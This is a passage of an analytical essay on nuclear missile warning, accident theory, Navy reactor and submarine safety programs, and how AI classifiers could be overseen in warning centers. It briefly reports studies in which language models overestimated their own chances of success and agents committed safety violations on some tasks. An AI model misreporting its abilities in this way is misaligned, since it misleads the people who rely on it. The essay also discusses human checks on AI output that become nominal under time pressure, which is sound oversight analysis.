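| Given to the president | Minutes 8–17 (9 minutes) | 2 minutes |
| Absorbed by an earlier deadline | Minutes 8–15 (7 minutes) | None |
| Absorbed by enemy missiles that arrive two minutes sooner | Minutes 8–15 (7 minutes) | None, unless radar also detects them sooner |
| Given to the warning teams for checking | Minutes 10–17 (7 minutes) | 2 minutes |

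If nothing else changes, the president gains two minutes, but only at the start, when he knows least, because the radar report arrives no earlier.

In the third row, the military moves the deadline earlier. Commanders might well want a margin, because in Blair's timeline the last US missiles leave their silos just as the first warheads land. The president still has seven minutes but may have to decide before the radars have confirmed anything, so AI would make a mistaken launch more likely even if it worked perfectly.

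If an adversary fields faster missiles or moves its submarines closer, the president also ends up with seven minutes. He would have had five without AI, so the software has prevented a loss of two minutes. The adversary may make the same calculation about American weapons, and both sides could then pay for faster systems without gaining any time.

A direct machine-to-machine link would send the software's assessment into the president's conference at minute 2, without a report from the warning teams. The president would get nine minutes, as in the second row, but would lose the people who have stopped nearly every false alarm so far. The three minutes they spend checking are already slack, because someone can still stop the process easily during that time. Removing those minutes would exchange one kind of slack for another and bring more false alarms to the president, who is the person least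 able to investigate them.

The two minutes would probably be best given to the warning teams. They would have the software's assessment at minute 2 and could try to disprove it until minute 4. Unlike the president, they know the sensors and can look at the original readings.

Satellite warning is a discouraging precedent for the hope that AI will give decision-makers more time. Satellites detect a launch roughly ten minutes before radars do, and the United States began to rely on them in the 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, the government wrote launch on warning into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It therefore used at least some of the extra minutes for an option that requires a quick decision. Satellites weren't the only reason, since a Strategic Air Command history from 1968 already favored launching on warning in response to Soviet submarines.

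### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more, and it gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

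Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had been taught to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Specialists watching the satellites' optical images couldn't see a missile, though poor light over the launch area made that evidence weak. The ground radars could not yet have detected anything.

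After about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm. He then had to wait for the radars, which found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes. In later interviews, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at roughly even and recalled that no rule set how long an officer could think before reporting a strike.

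Petrov kept a false warning from reaching leaders who had reason to believe it. No one can know whether he prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. Senior officers would have reviewed a report of an attack, and they could also have waited for the radars.

His doubt depended on several things that AI could preserve or remove. He had a second source in the optical images, which a single fused score would have hidden. He knew the system's weaknesses, and a learned classifier's would be harder to know. He also had five minutes, whereas the American teams in Blair's timeline have about three and would have only one if AI moved their deadline up to minute 2. But a classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds might never have raised the alarm. One of his reasons was also risky, because an attack on the Soviet leadership could have begun with just a few missiles, and the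 same reasoning might have led him to dismiss it.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multistage rocket whose early flight resembled that of an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

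The small number of missiles had reassured Petrov, but it could not reassure the Russian officers in 1995, because their planners feared that a single missile might explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. A missile from those waters could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes.

The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase that linked him to the nuclear forces. He conferred with his defense minister and the chief of the general staff while the radars kept tracking the rocket. About eight minutes after the launch, by the usual account, officers could see that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

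Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts doubt that he came close to ordering anything and suspect that he exaggerated the episode. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and nothing else suggested an attack. Still, the alarm reached Yeltsin, whereas officers dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 before they reached the president.

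More sensors would not have been enough in 1995, because the rocket was real and officers needed to know what it was for. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political context to judge whether it is a threat. The context missing in 1995 was a letter giving advance notice of the launch. Software that matched launches against such notices would have been useful and wouldn't have required machine learning.

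Faster detection could have made things worse. The longer the radars tracked the rocket, the more accurately officers could predict where it would fall. If software had alerted Yeltsin two minutes earlier, he would have seen a shorter, more ambiguous track and had to wait longer for one clear enough to reassure him. Earlier warning helps a leader only if he is allowed to use the extra time to wait for better data.

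### Do people check what a machine tells them?

Petrov doubted his computer, but people often accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more trust. The first could lead an officer in a warning center to believe a false alarm, and the second to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

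In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both errors on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and China. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI described as more or less thoroughly tested. The researchers measured how much the advice changed participants' answers.

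People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser also affected how much people relied on it.

Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying ordinary citizens by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That is reasonable for a first look at a new kind of aid, but missile warning crews differ more from the public. They train on one system for months, work in teams, and know that a mistake could be disastrous. They also handle false alarms constantly, which should make them more skeptical than a survey participant. If a learned filter removed most of those alarms, crews would lose some of that practice, and the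 remaining alarms would seem more believable.

The finding about partial knowledge is probably the most useful for training. A short course on AI might make officers more confident in the software without teaching them when it fails. But the study measured general background in AI, and an officer could know a lot about language models without knowing how a particular classifier handles sunlight on clouds.

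The experiment provides less evidence about time pressure, which matters most in nuclear warning. Horowitz and Kahn offered no new hypothesis about it because they considered it well established that people rely more on automation when they are short of time. If so, officers are least likely to check the system's output in the minutes after a satellite alarm.

Evidence on trained crews comes mainly from accidents. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defense. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, design and procedure can reduce it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Those crews were trained,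 so training alone doesn't protect against the bias if it teaches people to defer to the system. But accidents can't show how often automation bias occurs, because investigators rarely study cases where a crew correctly overruled the machine.

A better experiment would use serving warning officers and their own equipment. It would vary how much time they had and whether they could see the separate sensor readings, and include both false alarms and simulated attacks. If such a study exists, it is probably classified.

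### How much of the coupling comes from AI?

Missile flight times and launch-on-warning plans made the process tightly coupled long before machine learning. If the government removed the AI but kept these plans, the president in Blair's timeline would still have about seven minutes. His deadline at minute 17 would disappear if the government kept the AI but decided never to launch before a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack.

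The deadline comes mainly from the land-based missiles. Submarines at sea can survive an attack, and bombers can move if they have enough warning, but missiles in silos must be launched before the incoming warheads arrive or they will be destroyed. In Blair's timeline, US submarines begin to fire at minute 35 or later, after Russian warheads have landed.

Chambers and colleagues point out that the United States has had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and they consider a mistaken mass launch extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option, because a Russian leader who can't be sure of destroying the silos has less reason to attack them. The argument is serious, but by keeping the option, the government accepts tight coupling for the sake of deterrence. AI that saved two minutes would reduce the resulting risk only slightly, far less than taking missiles off alert would.

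The study also describes a greater risk than a false alarm with no preceding crisis. In the middle of a war, with some of their sensors damaged, leaders might correctly detect an attack but misjudge its purpose and respond in a way that makes things worse. They could have hours to decide, so faster detection would barely help, whereas a persuasive but wrong assessment of the enemy's intentions could do great harm.

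AI adds coupling when its output starts the next step automatically, or when planners set deadlines that only a machine can meet. Coupling from deadlines is hard to reverse. If an organization moves its reporting deadline from minute 4 to minute 2, it can't switch off the software without missing the deadline, even if officers have come to distrust the software.

### When the human in the loop can't check

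Hays warns that nominal human oversight often breaks down under time pressure, complexity and automation bias. A person's approval still has some value if nothing happens without it. No US nuclear weapon can be launched lawfully unless the president orders it, so if he hesitates, the missiles aren't launched. The need for his order loosens the coupling even if he can't evaluate any sensor readings. With a human on the loop, the process continues unless someone stops it, so a person who is too slow or confused to object provides no slack.

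But a pause doesn't make the warning any more accurate. Suppose a warning officer approves 95 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones. His approval then multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 9.5. If he only has time to look at the software's score, he might approve 95 percent of both, and his approval would leave the odds unchanged. It could also make matters worse by giving the president false confirmation, since he would hear that an experienced officer had backed the software's warning.

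An officer who rejects alarms at random because he distrusts the machine is as likely to reject a real warning as a false one. To tell them apart, he needs evidence that the software hasn't used, or at least the original readings and enough time to check whether they support its answer.

Before it installs the software, a government can test how much time officers need to tell real alarms from false ones. It can give them simulated alarms of both kinds and shorten the time allowed until they approve false alarms as often as real ones. If that happens at three minutes, a system that allows them one minute has no meaningful human check at that step, even if policy requires human control. Commanders should then give the officers more time or tell the president plainly that nobody has checked the machine's assessment.

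## Do nuclear submarines show that such systems can be run safely?

A submarine's reactor seems to belong next to Three Mile Island on Perrow's chart. It has the same basic design, but it sits inside a warship whose crew lives beside it and depends on it for air, fresh water and propulsion. The US Navy has run such reactors since the 1950s and reports that none has had an accident. That record gives high-reliability theorists a very strong counterexample to Perrow's theory.

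The figures come from the organization responsible for the reactors, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors. By December 2024, it had counted more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and 177 million miles on submarines and aircraft carriers. The program reports no reactor accident in that time and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The totals have since passed 7,700 reactor-years, according to The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, and 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

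The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial plants but not warships, so outsiders see much less of the Navy's reactors. But surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have found that nuclear-powered ships have no discernible effect on the environment. The Navy would struggle to hide a large radioactive release in port, though it might be able to hide minor damage to a core at sea.

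Even if the Navy's record is taken at face value, 7,700 reactor-years without an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 2,600 reactor-years. This is the same calculation used for the cable settings on the *Enterprise*. The Navy has 97 reactors, so a rate just below that limit would still mean an accident roughly every 26 years. Three Mile Island is the only accident of its severity in about 5,000 reactor-years at American commercial plants. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one in five chance of a clean record. The record alone therefore doesn't show that the Navy does better than the commercial industry Perrow started from, and the case for the Navy also depends on how it runs its reactors.

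### How Naval Reactors keeps control

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. He gave its headquarters authority over all reactor work, from research to disposal, and Congress later wrote that arrangement into law. A small staff of engineers still makes all major technical decisions, and headquarters keeps representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to check the work.

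Rickover also interviewed officer candidates himself. Houston (2026), the present director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2027 President’s Budget Request* that he still interviews hundreds of them. New operators spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School, then 24 weeks learning to run a working reactor. They have to qualify again on every ship they join. All officers must later pass an examination set by headquarters, and they must complete a headquarters course for future captains before they can command a nuclear-powered ship.

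The reactors are conservative designs. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes them as small, relatively uncomplicated and inherently stable, so they can cope with changes in operation without immediate action by the crew. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf* in 1957, then chose pressurized water for all its later ships. It also compares the condition of used cores with the designers' predictions.

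Ships must report even small departures from normal operation to headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined Naval Reactors as a possible model for NASA in its *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its seven astronauts. The board found that news of problems there reached decision-makers by more than one path and that leaders encouraged dissent and bad news. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves.

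In *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995), Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender used the nuclear submarine to answer Perrow directly. They argued that a strong shared culture both supports and tempers the formal controls, making a high-risk system reliable. This is the high-reliability theorists' usual solution to Perrow's dilemma about authority. Headquarters decides how the reactor should work, and the crew understands the reasons well enough to respond sensibly to unexpected events.

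A defender of Perrow can reply that culture gets too much credit for the Navy's safety record. A reactor that tolerates a slow response is more loosely coupled than the one at Three Mile Island, and a simpler one has fewer hidden interactions, so the Navy may have succeeded partly by building reactors with these properties. This reply is fair, but it concedes that an organization can choose how complex and tightly coupled its technology is. If so, knowing that a system is a nuclear reactor does little to help us judge whether accidents are inevitable.

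### The loss of *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. No one knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 percent below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were weak. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room, where the crew couldn't reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface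 by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

This is very close to what Perrow meant by a system accident. A leak, an electrical fault and ice in a pipe combined faster than anyone could respond. On land, shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but *Thresher* needed power to drive to the surface. The Navy doesn't count the loss as a reactor accident, so a reactor record can be perfect even when a submarine is lost partly because its reactor shut down.

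### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within two months of the sinking. The program certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. Sullivan stressed that it does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, for which the Navy has other programs.

Engineers draw a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for keeping water out or recovering from a flood. The Navy checks the design, materials, construction and tests of everything inside the boundary, and it requires a signed record of each job. It refuses certification without that record, even if the work was good. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document what they did and restore the system to its certified condition.

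Three separate offices share control. One sets the technical standards, another manages cost and schedule, and the third audits the work. Each can stop a certification until the others resolve its concern.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified, it had lost only one more, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate. He thought SUBSAFE would not have prevented that loss. Better submarines probably explain part of the improvement, since the earlier figure includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. The program's scope is also narrow. SUBSAFE was never meant to prevent fires in dock, such as the one a shipyard worker set aboard USS *Miami* in 2012, which led the Navy to scrap the submarine.

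The program also nearly went wrong in a way that fits Sagan's argument. In the mid-1980s, when the Navy had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, reviewers found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had ordered the first review in 1984 without waiting for another sinking, and in 1985 it set up an independent office to audit the work. High-reliability theorists can count this as a success because the Navy caught its own decline, but it is also a warning that a long safe record weakens the habits that produced it.

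### The comparison with NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that checks Air Force rockets before launch.

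Its most important finding was that the two Navy programs gave control of technical requirements to a separate technical authority, so a manager who was running late couldn't waive a safety rule. At NASA, the managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled the technical requirements. The Navy also taught its people about past disasters much more systematically. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had put more than 5,000 of them through a course on NASA's loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

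The board used both accident theories, though it thought neither was entirely appropriate. It wanted NASA to adopt the high-reliability belief that serious accidents can be prevented, because people who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could avoid. It took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection add complexity and can fail in unexpected ways. It also accepted that no organization working with such technology can avoid accidents forever.

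This is good evidence that NASA lacked something the Navy had, but weaker evidence that the Navy's practices cause its safety. The board compared NASA, which had just had a disaster, with three organizations chosen because they were successful. It did not look for organizations that had similar practices but had failed. Its view of the Navy may also have been too favorable. NASA's own briefings had described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation, but the board found that this was untrue. NASA had learned about the Navy largely through an exchange in which, as Sullivan told Congress, the Navy did nearly all the describing.

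### Three different jobs

A missile submarine's crew has to run a reactor, navigate underwater and keep control of the missiles. The Navy's reactor statistics cover only the first of these jobs, though people often cite the Navy's "nuclear safety record" as if it covered everything a nuclear submarine does.

| Job | Who is mainly responsible ashore | How a crew learns that it has made a mistake | Record |
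|---|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor | Naval Reactors | Instruments respond every day | No reported reactor accident |
| Navigating the submarine | Fleet commanders | Often it doesn't, unless the submarine hits something | Several serious groundings and collisions |
| Controlling the missiles | Strategic Command for orders, Strategic Systems Programs for the weapons | Drills, inspections and test launches | No publicly known accidental or unauthorized launch |

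Strategic Systems Programs is a separate Navy command. Its director described its mission to Congress as deterring strategic attack by providing nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities (Wolfe, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Because Rickover's organization does not run it, its record has to be judged on separate evidence.

The navigation record is much worse than the reactor record. In February 2001, USS *Greeneville* surfaced rapidly beneath a Japanese fishery training ship off Hawaii during a demonstration for civilian guests, sinking the ship and killing nine people. In January 2005, USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring most of the crew. USS *Connecticut* hit another in the South China Sea in October 2021, and the Navy called the accident preventable and dismissed the captain. In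 February 2009, two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic while each was trying to avoid detection by any other vessel.

In the American cases, the reactors came through safely, and the captains had all completed Naval Reactors' training. A general culture of care can't explain why some of the same people, on the same ships, did very well at running the reactor and worse at navigating. The likelier explanation is that the Navy designed the reactor and can measure what it does, while a submerged crew has to infer its natural surroundings from charts and sound. The crew usually avoids active sonar because it could reveal the submarine.

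Missile warning is more like navigating a submarine than running its reactor, because warning officers, like navigators, depend on indirect signals, and someone else controls what they are looking for. The same contrast appeared on the carrier *Enterprise*, which ran aground even though its flight operations were excellent.

### Cheating, and the Soviet record

The reactor program has also had cases of misconduct. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on USS *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear program for cheating on qualification exams at a training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for about seven years.

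Both cases affected the honest records and repeated examinations that are supposed to make the program safe. Neither led to an accident, perhaps because the reactors can run safely despite some dishonesty, or because the other checks were sufficient. The Charleston cheating came to light because a sailor reported it, as high-reliability theorists would hope, but it is worrying that nobody reported it earlier.

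Accidents on Soviet submarines are the best evidence that organization matters. In July 1961 the missile submarine K-19 lost coolant from one of its reactors in the North Atlantic. The Soviet Union had rushed the submarine into service without a backup cooling system, so the crew had to build one from spare pipes, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. In August 1985 a reactor on K-431 exploded while workers were refueling it near Vladivostok, killing ten people. Both submarines used pressurized-water reactors, as American submarines do. Nine more men died after a 1968 accident on K-27, which had a liquid-metal reactor.

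The two navies had similar reactors but different safety records, which is hard to explain if technology alone determines the risk, as a simple reading of Perrow suggests. The Soviet accidents don't show how much of the difference came from habits and how much from design, because the same leadership that hurried the crews also left out the backup cooling system. Leaving it out also made the reactors more tightly coupled. An organization's choices can therefore greatly change the risk, and some do so by changing the two properties Perrow identified, interactive complexity and coupling.

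### Why a missile submarine can wait

The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, each able to carry 20 Trident missiles. The submarines are almost impossible to find once submerged, so an attack on US missile silos would not destroy the ones at sea. A president who relies on them can wait for radar data, for a nuclear explosion or for days of investigation, and still retaliate.

Nuclear submarines have far more slack than land-based missiles. This also limits what can be learned from them about nuclear warning, because their crews never have to decide within minutes whether an attack is real. They receive an order, check that it is authentic and carry it out. They would find it hard to question a mistaken order, because a submarine that transmits may give away its position. Most of the slack is therefore in Washington, before the president decides.

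Until the late 1990s, the officers of a US missile submarine could physically launch its missiles without a code from anyone ashore, although they had no authority to do so. No crew ever did, which is good evidence of the Navy's discipline but little evidence of whether people can recognize a false warning.

The same submarines can reduce an adversary's slack, because a missile fired from close to Russia would leave Russian leaders very little time to respond.

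### What would carry over to AI in missile warning

Naval Reactors changes its technology slowly. Houston told the Senate subcommittee that the reactor for the new *Columbia* class of missile submarine had taken more than two decades to develop. The Navy also recently refueled two older submarines with cores that had been in storage for several decades. Developers of a learned classifier, by contrast, may want to retrain it every few months, especially if an adversary has tested a new missile.

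That difference can be overcome. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, studied how the Navy introduced new technology into its attack submarines between 1970 and 2000 without losing reliability. The Navy kept a stable platform and changed its parts module by module. SUBSAFE has also accepted submarines with electronic controls that depend on computers. A warning center could treat a classifier as a module in the same way, as long as its output goes only to a few known places and the center can work without it. The center could also apply SUBSAFE's rule for reopened systems, so that retraining a model would cancel its certificate until someone retested it.

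The harder problem is deciding what the certificate should require. A SUBSAFE inspector can reject a pipe joint because engineers know how strong it must be at a given depth. The properties of the metal and the water pressure are well understood, and neither changes in response to the inspection. Nobody can state an equivalent standard for a learned classifier, because it is tested only on simulated attacks and an adversary can change missiles or tactics after the tests.

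Reactor operators have never seen a meltdown in their own fleet, and they practice for accidents as warning officers practice for attacks. The operators' practice is more informative because the same physics governs normal operation and accidents. Engineers can therefore calculate much of what would happen in an accident and test the calculations on working reactors and used cores. Warning officers learn much less about a real attack from quiet days, because the adversary would decide what form it took.

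The submarine community has noticed that success with familiar work may not extend to new work. In a talk published by the Naval Submarine League, a speaker from Strategic Systems Programs said the command did familiar work well but found new endeavors harder, and sometimes wondered about its own people, "How could they do that?"

The most transferable part of the Navy's system is probably its independent technical authority. An office with its own budget and no responsibility for delivery dates could refuse to allow a machine-learning model to be used in a warning center until it had passed the agreed tests. NASA's safety offices lacked that power before both shuttle disasters. But Rickover's engineers could also use decades of measurements to judge whether a reactor was safe enough to approve, and an office for warning software would not have comparable data.

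## Can an organization be highly reliable when some of its judgments come from AI?

An independent office could keep a bad model out of a warning center, but the crew would still work every day with the models the office approved. The best-known account of how careful crews work comes from the organizational psychologists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. They built on the Berkeley field studies and, with David Obstfeld, described five habits in a 1999 chapter. According to Psych Safety's summary of the chapter, the habits together produce "mindfulness", a detailed awareness of what is happening and the ability to act on it.

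- **Preoccupation with failure:** People treat every lapse or near-miss as a possible sign of trouble elsewhere. If they find none for a long time, they suspect that they aren't looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** They keep several explanations open and recruit people with different training who will argue for them.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** A small group always knows the current state of the system and checks whether known causes explain what it is doing.
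- **Commitment to resilience:** Teams practice recovering from surprises by combining familiar actions in new ways.
- **Deference to expertise:** In a crisis, the decision goes to the person who best understands the problem, whatever their rank.

The 1999 chapter called the last habit "under-specification of structures", meaning that anyone could halt operations and that news of a problem spread widely instead of following a fixed reporting path.

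None of these habits requires perfect equipment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites the research as evidence that organizations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable components if they actively manage the components' limits. If that is right, a crew could use an imperfect model safely.

### People and AI as one organization

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argued in 2018 that the people and the AI must form a high-reliability organization together, because a human organization deploys every AI system. In his view, the AI should monitor itself, the crew and its surroundings for anomalies, near-misses and side effects, and combine several different models in case one contains a critical error. People should be able to predict its behavior, and it should help them improvise. It should also estimate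 its own expertise and that of each teammate, so that it can send a problem to the right person.

His slides for a talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, define some of these abilities mathematically. The anomaly score of a new reading is

score = −log P(new reading | earlier readings and actions)

With natural logarithms, a reading that the model gave a 1 in 10 chance scores 2.3, and one that it gave a 1 in a million chance scores 13.8. A high score shows that something is odd but not why. To find the cause, software can compare several scores. In Dietterich's example from a network of African weather stations, a temperature reading and a humidity reading are unlikely to occur together. If the temperature readings look normal over time, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

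Near-misses are harder to detect because nothing bad happened. Dietterich defines a near-miss as a case in which a slight change to a recent state or action would have made the outcome far worse. Detecting one therefore requires a causal model. A warning center's software would have to predict how officers, a president and an adversary would have reacted if a false alarm had gone further. According to Shanahan, no current model can do this.

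Dietterich also graded the field, with A as the best grade.

| Ability | AI alone | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near-misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising solutions | F | D |

The grades are one researcher's judgment and are several years old, but their pattern is still instructive because adding people raised the grade only for improvising. The researcher blamed the drop in situational awareness on poor displays and communication.

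Dietterich argues that AI shouldn't be deployed where the organization can't be highly reliable, and he uses face recognition as an example. Across 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks the police could still use the system safely if people checked every alarm. He can't imagine any organization that would make the same software safe in the body camera of an officer in a gunfight. A warning desk also receives mostly false alarms, but under launch on warning it may have little more time to check them than the officer would.

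### What current systems have shown

Recent tests cover only part of Dietterich's list. The best evidence is on how well language models predict their own success at tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success. Most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models did improve.

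*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a computer task from its description alone. On two benchmarks, the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. The worst-calibrated, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

The amount by which models overstated their chances of success differed between models and grew on the harder benchmark, so users can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Some models corrected their estimates after failures, while others did not. A model that misjudges which tasks it can do can't be trusted to decide when to call a specialist.

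*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability and assesses it by whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it degrades gracefully in unfamiliar conditions, whether it recognizes when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on this research, reliability trailed accuracy by a large margin. Even GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations on 6 and 12 percent of tasks, respectively.

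These results concern language models and agents doing office and computing work. Engineers can more easily correct a narrow classifier's scores, because they can compare them with thousands of recorded tracks. There seems to be no comparable recent demonstration of software that detects near-misses or models its human teammates' expertise, so a warning center shouldn't depend on either ability.

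### A warning desk that receives confidence scores

Scholars of reliability have only begun to write about AI. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes applying the five principles to AI agents themselves. Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, thinks AI is as likely to improve reliability as to create new risks. In *The AI Two-Step*, he asks whether an organization uses AI to enhance its staff's abilities or to replace them. The choice affects repairs, for example, because staff can step in quickly only if they can see how the technology works.

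Neither work discusses nuclear command, so applying the principles to a warning desk is an inference. In a hypothetical case, a small crew receives alerts, each with a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that an object is a rocket. An outside supplier maintains the model that produces the scores.

| Principle | The crew | The model | The supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Logs every doubtful alert, even if the score proved right | Flags inputs unlike its training data | Reports faults that any of its customers find |
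| Reluctance to simplify | Judges the readings before seeing the score | Shows what each sensor contributed | Discloses the data and simulations behind the score |
| Sensitivity to operations | Tracks how often each version's scores prove right | Displays its version and the age of its data | Announces and retests every change |
| Commitment to resilience | Drills with the model switched off or wrong | Withdraws its score when inputs fail | Keeps the previous version ready |
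| Deference to expertise | Lets any officer challenge a score | Sends unclear cases to a specialist | Keeps an engineer on call |

Preoccupation with failure becomes harder to sustain as the model improves. If false alarms fall from several a day to several a month, officers have little to log, and the University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* warns that success leads to overconfidence and complacency. Supervisors could slip simulated false tracks into the feed, but they would have to prevent them from spreading to other command posts, which happened with the training tape in 1979. The supplier may also hesitate to report faults that could lead to the loss of its contract.

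A single score is a simplification. If the Defense Innovation Unit's missile-tracking software were as fast as the unit wants, an officer would normally see the score before forming an opinion. The desk could hide the score for the first minute, but that would take up one of the three minutes that American warning teams now have. If commanders shortened the deadline, crews would probably drop this precaution first.

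The hardest part of sensitivity to operations is noticing that an update has changed what a score means. Suppose the desk receives 20 alerts a month with a score near 0.9, and on average 18 turn out to be real rockets, mostly tests and space launches. After an update, only 80 percent of such alerts are real, or about 16 a month. But the old version would also have produced 16 or fewer by chance in about one month in eight, so one such month wouldn't reveal the change. A test on 2,000 such alerts would reveal it easily, because about 1,600 would be real rockets instead of 1,800.

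The crew can't run that test during a shift, and the supplier has an interest in passing its own update, so a government test office should run it and tell the crew in plain terms what 0.9 now means. This will be difficult if updates come often, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants models of weapons' performance to update continuously. It counts automated retraining and deployment as an advantage in bids. Even a good test would show only how often 0.9 means a rocket, because nobody has the data to work out how often it means an attack.

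Resilience depends on people who can still read the sensors without the model. If managers cut those posts because the model works well, drills with it switched off will show that the crew can't cope, but the drills won't restore the lost skills. Reinstalling the model's previous version would help the next shift, but it would not help officers already responding to an alarm.

Deference to expertise assumes that people know who the expert is. Officers understand the sensors and the current situation, while the supplier's engineers understand the model but are unlikely to be present. The model's score may reflect more recorded tracks than any officer has seen, so an officer's instinct isn't always the better guide. The Berkeley studies of subunits such as flight decks don't show how to divide authority with an outside supplier.

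A reasonable rule would let any officer dispute a score but not delete it. Senior officials would then hear, for example, that the model gives 0.9 and that the officer disagrees because the infrared image shows no plume. The rule would also require a separate human judgment to accompany every score that is passed on. Leaders would have more to weigh in a few minutes, but if an officer acting alone could delete a score, one mistake might hide a real attack.

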